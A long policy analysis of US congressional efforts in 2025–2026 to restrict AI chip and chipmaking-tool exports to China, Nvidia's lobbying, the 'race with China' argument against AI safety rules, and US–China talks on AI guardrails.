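Senators Banks and Warren led the GAIN AI Act (Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence), which kept the licensing system and added a condition. Before selling an advanced chip to China, a company would have to certify that American buyers had had the chance to buy the chip, that it had no backlog of American orders and the sale wouldn't create one, and that the Chinese buyer wasn't getting better terms. An early draft covered buyers in much more of the world.

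If a Chinese company ordered 50,000 chips while American cloud companies were still waiting for 200,000 of the same model, Nvidia couldn't truthfully certify that it had no backlog. It would have to fill the American orders first or give up the sale. In November 2025 Huang told investors that Blackwell sales were "off the charts". With demand that high, the act would have worked much like a ban on the best chips. It would have had less effect on the H20, which few American companies had reason to wait for.

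The main corporate supporters were Nvidia's customers. Microsoft backed the bill publicly, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's cloud division had privately told Senate staff that it did too. Anthropic also supported it. All three stood to benefit because the bill would give them priority in buying chips.

Nvidia said that it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones, so the bill addressed a problem that didn't exist. It also said the bill would restrict competition worldwide in any industry that used mainstream computing chips. Huang told reporters that the bill would do the United States more harm than Biden's diffusion rule.

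Critics also had practical objections. A backlog is hard to define when customers order a year or more ahead, and a company could place orders partly to keep a competitor's shipment waiting. The largest cloud companies would have gained more than start-ups or universities because they had the largest standing orders. It also wasn't clear that American data centres lacked chips. Although Microsoft supported the bill, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that he had chips in inventory that he couldn't plug in because the company was short of buildings with power. If other companies had the same problem, American companies could not always have used the chips that were sold to China.

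The Senate passed its version of the defence bill, which included the act, by 77 votes to 20 in October 2025. The House version had no equivalent, so negotiators from the two chambers had to decide whether to keep it. White House staff asked members of Congress to leave it out. Their own reason was that the act would have limited what Trump could offer Xi, and Trump offered the H200 only weeks later.

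On 3 December 2025, the day he met Trump, Huang also spoke privately to Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. One of them, John Kennedy, told reporters that Huang was not the person to ask for objective advice on selling technology to China. The negotiators left the act out that week, and Huang called the decision wise.

Lawfare, a publication on national security law, attributes the result to lobbying by the White House and Nvidia. The Business Times describes a lobbying effort that Nvidia led and the White House backed. The sequence of events doesn't show which of them had more influence. A president who wanted flexibility in trade talks would probably have opposed the act even if Nvidia hadn't lobbied against it. Negotiators also routinely drop provisions that only one chamber has passed.

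Lobbying budgets explain little of the outcome. Amazon alone spent nearly as much on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2025 as Nvidia did in the whole year, and Amazon was on the losing side, though it supported the act only in private and may not have tried very hard. The result fits Baumgartner's finding that support from senior officials predicts success better than money does. Part of the act's idea survived in the H200 rule that BIS issued six weeks later, which includes a similar certification about American customers.

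### The AI Overwatch Act

Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act on 18 December 2025, ten days after Trump cleared the H200. FDD Action, a hawkish advocacy group, gives the date of introduction in its endorsement of the bill, *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). Mast's bill would give Congress a part in deciding whether China should get the chips at all, whereas GAIN AI would have let sales go ahead once American buyers had what they wanted.

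The first version would have ended existing licences and refused all new ones until the administration sent Congress a national security strategy on AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports*. After that, each licence would have gone to Congress for a 30-day review. The bill also closed the gap that Nvidia had used when it designed the H20. According to PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, one House version includes the three processing limits from the BIS rules but also covers any chip whose memory bandwidth reaches 1,400 gigabytes per second, about a third of the H20's.

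The bill had two tiers by the time Mast's committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 on 21 January 2026. According to Lawfare, the lower tier covers the H200 and AMD's MI325X, the chips for which BIS had just relaxed its policy. Congress would review licences for these chips, and more powerful chips would be banned. The version in the defence bill bars sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, according to The Business Times. In December 2025 Senators Pete Ricketts and Chris Coons had proposed a 30-month freeze on any chips better than those China could already buy.

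The 30-day review would give Congress little power to block a licence. The Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can't cancel an executive decision by its own vote alone, so both chambers would have to pass a joint resolution, which the president could veto. Congress has had a similar power over arms sales since the 1970s and has never blocked one with it. In 2019 both chambers voted to stop sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed the resolutions and the Senate failed to override him. A review would still bring confidential licence applications to Congress's attention and expose applicants to a month of questions, which most would prefer to avoid.

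The 18-month bar is a much firmer limit, because the president would need a new law to lift it early. But it forbids sales that the administration wasn't allowing anyway, so Nvidia loses possible future sales more than current revenue. If Trump signed the bill in December 2026, the bar could end in June 2028, about three and a half years after Blackwell chips first shipped in volume. Trump cleared the H200 for sale to China when it was less than two years old. The bar therefore makes China wait longer for a given chip, and it prevents Trump from offering Xi a concession that he had considered in October 2025.

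### Renting and smuggling chips

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it by renting computing power from a data centre in, say, Malaysia and sending its training jobs over the internet. BIS has traditionally treated the sale of computing time as a service, not an export, so the chip controls didn't apply to it. In January 2026, the House passed a separate bill to give BIS authority over such remote access. The defence bill goes further and would make the Commerce Department require licences, according to Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, quoted in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026).

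The BIS rule of November 2026 mostly makes overseas data centres identify their users, while a licence requirement would let officials refuse those users access. The requirement would also affect companies that gained nothing from the H200 trade. Microsoft and Amazon supported GAIN AI, but they could lose business under this provision because cloud companies own or lease many of the chips that Chinese firms rent abroad.

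The Chip Security Act deals with smuggling. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, 2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as the central guess. The range is wide because nobody counts smuggled goods, so the estimate had to be based on press reports, online sales listings and the needs of Chinese laboratories. On 8 December 2025, the day Trump announced the H200 policy, federal prosecutors in Texas described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Workers in American warehouses had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.

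Chip smuggling usually goes through a buyer in a country where the chips can legally be sold. The buyer, often a new company with no other business, then ships them to China. BIS can check the customer before the sale, but it has few inspectors abroad to look for the chips afterwards.

The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would have given exporters six months to build location verification into the most advanced chips. It would also have required them to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted or tampered with. Shepardson and Freifeld describe the version in the defence bill more loosely, as new requirements for businesses to track their chips.

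Asher Brass and Onni Aarne explain how verification could work without satellite positioning in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024). A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so

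maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres. The nearest part of China is about 2,000 kilometres away. Even a signal travelling at the speed of light in a vacuum could cover only 1,500 kilometres each way, so a faster connection wouldn't help a smuggler.

The test can prove that a chip is near the server, but not that it is far away, because a slow reply may come from a congested network. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip, though BIS would at least have a list of missing chips to ask about. A thief who extracted the secret key could answer from anywhere. The requirement would do nothing about chips that smugglers have already moved.

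Nvidia objected that built-in controls would create weaknesses for hackers to exploit and would make foreign customers distrust American chips. It had evidence for the second point, because China's internet regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking when it summoned the company over the H20 in July 2025. AMD also lobbied on the bill in the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had built software that could estimate a chip's location, partly from communication delays, and that customers could choose to install. That made it difficult to argue that tracking was impractical, but people still disagreed about whether it should be compulsory and who would see the results.

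### The MATCH Act

The third bill, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act (U.S. House of Representatives, *MATCH Act*, 2026), concerns the machines that make chips. The Netherlands already keeps ASML's most advanced lithography machines out of China. Chinese factories use an older type, which prints circuits with deep ultraviolet light, and can make chips good enough for AI by repeating the printing step several times.

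As introduced in April 2026, the bill would have banned exports of deep ultraviolet machines to all of China and restricted five Chinese chip companies by name, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. It also covered servicing of the machines, which need regular maintenance and spare parts. Allied governments would have had 150 days to adopt equivalent rules. If they didn't, the United States would have extended its foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to goods made abroad with American technology. That would let the United States restrict ASML's exports, because the company makes light sources for its machines in San Diego.

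The sponsors presented the bill partly as help for American business. American toolmakers such as Applied Materials already faced tighter limits than their Dutch and Japanese competitors. The existing arrangement "puts American companies last", according to a statement in Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*. Stigler would expect an industry to welcome a rule that restricts its foreign competitors, but that doesn't make the rule bad policy. If American toolmakers stay out of China and ASML takes their orders, the controls cost American companies money and China still gets the machines.

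The bill is also relevant to Huang's argument that Huawei will fill any gap Nvidia leaves, because Huawei's manufacturers need foreign machines to expand. Stricter equipment controls would therefore make a ban on chip sales more effective and would also weaken a future competitor of Nvidia. The main harms would be to ASML, which made about a third of its machine sales in China in 2025, and to relations with the Dutch and Japanese governments.

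Negotiators weakened this bill. The original included a countrywide ban on a whole class of machines. McGuire told Reuters that the December text was softer but would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can currently buy. The change is a real concession, but it's unclear who won it, since ASML, the toolmakers and the allied governments all had reasons to ask for one.

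| Subject | Earlier proposal | December 2026 text, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | End existing licences, refuse new ones until a strategy reaches Congress, then review each for 30 days | Ban on Blackwell-class sales for at least 18 months, and a role for Congress in advanced chip exports |
| Remote access | Authority for BIS to control it | Commerce must require a licence |
| Tracking | Location verification in chips within six months | New duties for businesses to track their chips |
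| Chipmaking machines | Countrywide ban on deep ultraviolet lithography machines | Ban on American technology in several advanced tools |

### The lobbying

Some of the opposition went through the Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade group for American chip companies. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, has long sat on the association's board, and CBS News reports that he helped direct its lobbying as part of the nearly $10.5 million effort to preserve sales to China. Turner (2026) summarizes the CBS investigation in *Brian Mast* and reports that a former association official told CBS that Teter had co-opted the group. Turner also reports that the association spent $1.8 million on lobbying in 2025, the most in its history, and that Nvidia's own lobbying staff grew from 4 people in 2022 to 34.

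The association also spent part of 2025 asking for larger tax credits for chip factories, so not all of its money went on China. Senator Banks has put Nvidia's lobbying at $5 million. That is close to what Nvidia disclosed for all its federal lobbying in 2025, so it must have spent less than that on any single bill.

The money may matter less than whose views the lobbying appeared to represent. A letter from a trade association looks like the view of a whole industry, but chip companies don't all have the same interests. Intel, for example, sells few of the chips that these bills cover. Nvidia says in its lobbying policy that a seat on an association's board doesn't mean it agrees with the association's positions. That disclaimer is normal, but it doesn't address the former official's complaint that the association had come to agree with Nvidia.

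Nvidia kept lobbying after the chip bills were added to the defence bill. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that in late September 2026 the two companies were asking the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions. The same approach had worked against GAIN AI. Meanwhile, Warren was pressing Trump to confirm that Huang would not take part in negotiations with China.

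### Huang's resignation and return

Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November 2026 after the disclosure of his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips. The board reinstated him 11 days later, and he has acknowledged the relationship in testimony to Congress. American officials accuse the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. A federal indictment alleges that Megaspeed helped divert AI technology to China, and the company denies wrongdoing. Senators asked Huang whether he had knowingly helped chips reach China. He told them he had shared no sensitive information, and he was due to answer more questions in private before the House Intelligence Committee on 10 December.

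No court has ruled on the allegations yet, but they matter to policy because they concern the weakness that the Chip Security Act is meant to fix. If a large, well-known customer could divert chips, checking customers before a sale isn't enough. Nvidia might have been deceived, which would be an argument for tracking the chips. If its executives knew about the diversion, that would be an argument against relying on the company's own certifications, as the H200 rule does.

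The affair also changed how Congress dealt with Nvidia. Teter testified in private on 2 December. Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings* reports that the senior Democrats on the two tax committees opened an investigation into the administration's dealings with the company.

### How much the scandal changed

The bills were well advanced before people outside Nvidia had reason to consider Huang's private life. Mast's committee approved AI Overwatch in January. It approved the MATCH Act on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). By mid-July House members were moving to put all three measures into the defence bill, and Beijing was already condemning them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). The House passed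 its version of the defence bill on 22 July. Nvidia and AMD went to the White House over the provisions in September, which suggests they didn't expect them to fail without opposition.

But GAIN AI had also passed one chamber, and the negotiators still dropped it. The House vote also doesn't show much support for chip controls in particular, since members were voting on the whole military budget and the bill passed 216 to 212, largely along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*).

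Negotiators who want to add a measure that belongs to another committee normally ask that committee's leaders to agree. For export controls, this meant Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, which had received the Senate version of AI Overwatch on 30 April, according to LegiScan's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's was the last approval the negotiators needed. He agreed to the three bills on 3 December, three weeks after Huang resigned.

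Exactly a year earlier, Huang had met the committee's Republicans in private, and negotiators had left GAIN AI out of the defence bill. This time he appeared before the committee at a public hearing, where members of both parties asked about espionage and smuggling. This fits Culpepper's argument about public attention, since siding with Nvidia became a risk once chip exports were publicly associated with spying.

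The timing isn't proof, since Scott might have agreed in December anyway. Committee chairs often hold back their consent until the last days of a negotiation. Members had also had another year to see how the administration used its discretion. Democrats had made an issue of chip controls when Trump met Xi in September, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Beijing's limits on imports had also shrunk the trade Nvidia was defending.

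The White House's position may also have changed. On the day Huang resigned, House Speaker Mike Johnson said there was growing consensus in Congress on limiting chip exports to China, according to CNA's *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Johnson rarely helps a bill that Trump is fighting hard, so his remark suggests that the administration's resistance had weakened. If so, Nvidia had lost its most important ally of 2025. The scandal is a likely reason, since few presidents would want to defend a company under that kind of suspicion.

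The scandal is probably why all three bills got into the final text in 2026, but it had little effect on what they contained. Their main ideas date from before November, and the MATCH Act came out weaker despite the scandal. Without the scandal, Congress might have passed only one or two of the bills, or put them all off for another year.

The defence bill would also ban Chinese vehicles from the American market until at least 2042, and General Motors and Toyota lobbied for the ban, according to Shepardson and Freifeld. The carmakers want to avoid Chinese competition at home. Security concerns therefore helped them in the same bill that hurt chip companies such as Nvidia, which wants to sell to China, so businesses are not united against controls on China.

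The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) contains a forestry act and a water projects act as well as the chip provisions. A member who voted against the bill over the chip provisions, or a president who vetoed it, would also be rejecting those two acts.

Even if the bill becomes law, Nvidia will have further chances to influence its implementation. The Commerce Department would have to write the licence requirement for remote access, and someone would have to decide how precise a chip's location report must be and how quickly an exporter must act on it. Much of that work would fall to BIS, whose head reportedly pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. The 18-month bar leaves officials much less discretion, which may be why Nvidia has most reason to dislike that provision, even though the company isn't making the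 sales it bans.

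## How the fear of losing to China is used in the debate

Nvidia and the sponsors of the chip bills wanted opposite policies, and each said the other's would help China win. Companies also argue that domestic safety rules would help China win. This argument became much more common after January 2025, when DeepSeek, a laboratory in Hangzhou, China, released its R1 model.

### What DeepSeek showed

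R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out long intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek released it on 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's inauguration, as an open-weight model, which anyone could download and run. DeepSeek's paper reported that R1 scored 79.8% on a set of American competition mathematics problems, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts R1 130 days behind the best closed models at its release. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 130 days earlier. R1 was also about 30 times cheaper than o1, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

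DeepSeek's estimate of $5.6 million for the final training run of V3, the model underneath R1, alarmed investors. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chip by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and said it had left out earlier research and failed experiments. Many commentators compared this estimate with the billions American companies spend in total. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that month that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, so the saving was real but far smaller than many commentators implied.

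On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, wiping out about $589 billion of market value, then the largest one-day loss any company had suffered. Investors feared that cheaper training meant fewer chip sales. Microsoft's Satya Nadella argued that people would use more AI if it were cheaper. Nvidia's shares had recovered by June.

R1 was poor evidence on whether export controls work. DeepSeek trained it on Nvidia's H800 chips, which do arithmetic as fast as the H100 because Nvidia had slowed only their connections to other chips. The H800 was legal to sell in China until the rules tightened in October 2023, so DeepSeek had not yet had to build a model under the tighter controls.

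### Three conclusions from one threat

David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, concluded that the United States should regulate less. On the day of the market fall, he wrote that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's AI order, which had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Lighter regulation benefits every developer that would otherwise have to comply, and their investors. Sacks was himself a venture capitalist and kept some technology holdings under a White House ethics waiver. OpenAI made a similar case in March 2025, when it cited Chinese competition in asking the White House for both relief from state AI laws and the right to train on copyrighted work.

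In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the United States should deny China chips. He wrote that DeepSeek's savings were roughly in line with the usual fall in costs, and that laboratories would spend such savings on larger models. He expected that keeping up would soon take millions of chips, which controls could keep out of China. Anthropic sells models that compete with DeepSeek's and sells no chips, so the policy costs it nothing. But his argument is also compatible with safety rules, because a country with a longer lead has more time to be careful.

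Howard Lutnick has argued both for denying chips to China and for selling them to it. At his confirmation hearing on 29 January 2025, he said that Nvidia chips had powered DeepSeek's model and that China should "stop using our tools to compete with us". By July, as commerce secretary, he was defending sales of Nvidia's H20 chip as a way to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. In between, the administration had agreed a trade truce with Beijing and Nvidia had lobbied hard, while DeepSeek's use of Nvidia chips hadn't changed.

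Nvidia gains most from the argument for selling chips to China, and Huang has combined it with the argument for regulating AI less. Looser rules on either would raise Nvidia's sales. On 5 November 2025 Huang told the Financial Times that "China is going to win the AI race", and blamed cheap Chinese electricity and new rules in American states. He softened this within hours, saying that China was "nanoseconds behind".

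It's hard to believe both that a few weeks of safety paperwork could lose the race with China and that it is safe to sell China hundreds of thousands of H200 chips. Sacks, who supported light regulation and chip exports, has said that market share shows who is winning. That makes his position consistent, but it treats the race as a contest for customers. A safety rule would matter in that contest only if it drove buyers to Chinese products, which is a much narrower complaint than the one he made in January 2025.

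### How far behind Chinese models are

Most estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI compare closed models with open-weight ones. This is a reasonable approximation because the leading closed models are American and the leading open-weight ones are Chinese, but it misses any closed Chinese model that is better than the open-weight ones.

Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, takes an open model's combined benchmark score from the testing company Artificial Analysis and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, had a score of 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. The best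 American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Open-weight models are further behind closed models in hacking than in general ability. On Epoch AI's general index, the lag averaged four months in the first months of 2026. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) uses an index that combines cybersecurity tests. On that index, the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports a similar cyber lag of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

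The US government's own estimate is longer still. CAISI (2026), the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. It treated models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, and assumed that

probability of solving a task = σ(ability of the model − difficulty of the task)

where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI then found the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. DeepSeek's model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of tasks on which DeepSeek's model has an even chance.

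DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of only two months. CAISI works for an administration that likes to report an American lead, but it committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results. Some of them were also private, which matters because developers can tune a model to public tests or train on the answers by accident. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones. It also found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1, so the panic of January 2025 came at an unusually good moment for China.

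Similar alarm followed Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3 in July 2026. *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) cites analysts who thought the model could narrow the gap with the United States within weeks. In a later joint British and American test, it performed well below the newest frontier models on preliminary cyber evaluations (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers three days after the launch because it ran out of computing power.

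That shortage is consistent with figures in *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), which reports that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Chinese state media call the chip controls self-defeating, but an expert quoted in the Global Times article *Washington uses Nvidia’s Huang as political leverage to expand tech restrictions* (2026) concedes that the controls "may delay China's access to certain high-end chips".

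The United States is therefore ahead by about three to eight months, depending on the test. The lead may be longer, since American laboratories have stronger models they haven't released. Part of China's speed may come from American models. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models, a practice known as distillation. If so, slower American progress would also slow Chinese laboratories somewhat.

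### What China regulates

Chinese law requires a check before release that no general American statute requires, although Sacks took it as obvious that China would not restrain its own companies. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator if it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, a category that covers most chatbots. The regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

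Under a February 2024 technical standard for the assessment, the company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. It also collects at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it is asked. Staff check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand.

Most of these risks are political or social, such as discrimination, breaches of privacy and incitement to subversion. The assessment does little to test whether a model could escape human control or help someone build a weapon. A government-backed safety framework from September 2025 discusses loss of control, but companies don't have to follow it. The 2023 rules also exempt research and internal use.

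Beijing also worries about falling behind. The first draft of its 2023 AI rules would have required AI output to be true and accurate, which no chatbot could guarantee, and officials weakened the requirement after companies and scholars objected. Angela Huyue Zhang argues in *High Wire* (2024) that regulators have enforced AI rules gently because the government wants the industry to grow. Even so, DeepSeek and Moonshot came within months of the frontier while having to register their chatbots and test them for forbidden answers. Pre-release testing evidently doesn't stop a laboratory from getting close to the frontier, at least when the regulator wants it to succeed.

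### How much American rules would slow developers

Biden's order, which Sacks blamed for slowing AI companies, can't have slowed them much, because nearly every released model was below its reporting threshold, according to outside estimates in January 2025.

The safety laws passed in California and New York require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but developers don't need permission to release a model. If a company hired 50 people for this work at $500,000 each, it would spend $25 million a year, which is less than the cost of a single frontier training run, and training would continue on schedule. Fifty conflicting state laws would be more of a burden, which is an argument for a single federal standard.

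A compulsory delay would have a larger effect. If American law had delayed each new model by 30 days for outside testing, and nothing else had changed, Raschka's 93-day gap would have been 63 days. A six-month licensing process would have eliminated the lead on that measure, though not on CAISI's. These figures probably overstate the loss, because a developer could keep using the unreleased model to help build the next one. The fear of losing to China is therefore a serious objection to slow licensing or an American pause, but a weak one to reporting rules.

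American rules can also give only limited protection. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. Nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. If the United States kept an American model with dangerous hacking skills off the market, a Chinese model with similar skills might be free to download half a year later. Software companies could use that time to repair their products, but lasting protection would need China's cooperation.

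### A model of the race

Rivalry can make AI more dangerous even if every developer would rather be careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows this with a simple game in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking more precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

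A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1 both begin at full safety, and neither knows how capable either team is. If one lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning is worth 1, so the team gains 0.01. It also adds a 1% chance of disaster to the half of cases in which it would have won anyway, so it loses 0.005. The gain is larger, so the team makes the cut, and its rival does the same. As safety falls, a win becomes worth less, and the gain and loss balance at s = 0.5. Each team still wins half the time, but the chance of disaster has risen from zero to 50%.

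With n teams, the general result for this case is

s = μ / (e × n), or 1 if that comes to more than 1

More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
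| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, the race is safest when teams don't know how capable any of them are. When they know everyone's capability, the leader takes more risks if a rival is close behind, because it cuts its safety level to its lead divided by e. With e = 1, a lead of 0.5 means a safety level of 0.5, and a lead of 0.1 means 0.1. The average lead between two teams is a third, so the chance of disaster is two thirds.

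Both sides of the China debate can find support in the paper. Chip controls could lengthen the leader's lead, and diplomacy could reduce enmity. Those who oppose American rules can point out that a safe team may lose to a careless one. The paper doesn't examine a rule that binds only one team, but its assumptions allow us to work out an example. If one of the two ignorant teams with e = 1 must stay at full safety and its rival knows this, the rival does best at a safety level of about 0.82. The bound team's chance of winning falls from 50% to 33%, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 12%. The rival can be more careful because it no longer expects the other team to neglect safety. A one-sided rule does help the rival, as its opponents object, but in this example it still makes both teams better off.

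The model omits a lot. It assumes one race with one prize, in which a team can't copy the leader, steal from it or buy chips from it. It also assumes that safety work never makes a product better, although customers do pay for reliable models. Armstrong and colleagues note that real teams would have vague information and might dislike some rivals more than others. The model also leaves out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Some politicians come close to talking about China that way, and for them the one-sided rule would look much worse.

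### Is there really a race?

Some scholars think talk of a race helps to create one. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that this language could encourage developers to cut corners and make cooperation harder, even if no government was racing yet. In the terms of the model, such language raises e. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) goes further and argues that there was little evidence that the Chinese state was trying to reach superintelligence first. Most Chinese policy aimed to get AI into factories, hospitals and government offices. A Cold War precedent is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians demanded more weapons to catch up with a Soviet lead that turned out not to exist.

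The counterargument is that the rivalry exists regardless of what Americans say about it. A 2017 Chinese government plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. DeepSeek's founder has said the company aims to build artificial general intelligence, a system that can match people at most mental work. Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of the leading models with far fewer chips, which takes determination. A country could also use today's models for cyberattacks or surveillance without any interest in superintelligence.

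There is strong evidence that the US and China are commercial and military rivals, but much less that Beijing is racing for a single decisive breakthrough. The claim that a delay of a few weeks could be fatal makes sense only if Beijing is in such a race. Companies that benefit from the fear of losing to China have little reason to distinguish between the two kinds of competition.

### What Trump and Xi said about AI

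If the United States can't regulate AI because China won't, an agreement between them would remove the obstacle. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, AI guardrails came up at their first meeting, in Beijing in May, but the two leaders signed nothing.

At the White House on 24 September, Xi said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Trump had posted earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. According to China's written account of the talks, reported in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two sides could continue an AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI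 guardrails* (2026) reports that officials had just held such a dialogue while Trump was rejecting guardrails in public.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after the US had tightened its rules on renting chips abroad. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to set up "minimum guardrails", and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition. Trump rejected global regulation of AI that day, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

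Xi's position weakens the claim that China would never accept limits on AI. But stating a position does not bind China to it, and a country that is behind has good reason to want the country that is ahead to slow down. China has also not said how anyone would check that it was complying with an agreement.

Only the American side has reported the most specific commitment. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how this would work. Biden and Xi had made a narrower promise in November 2024, that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons,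 and both governments put it in writing.

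## The AI investment boom as an argument against regulation

Opponents of AI rules also argue that technology companies are spending so much on data centres that a rule that frightened investors could cause an American recession. Officials worry about growth and jobs even without lobbying, so this argument is the most likely source of structural power in AI policy. Its strength depends on how much of the spending adds to American output, and on whether safety rules would reduce that spending.

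### The size of the boom

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent about $250 billion on capital expenditure in 2024 and more than $410 billion in 2025. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

| Capital expenditure, $ billions | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 guidance, as of October |
|---|---|---|---|
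| Amazon | 83 | 132 | about 220 |
| Alphabet | 53 | 91 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 39 | 72 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 76 | 118 | about 170 |
| Total | about 250 | about 413 | 720–740 |

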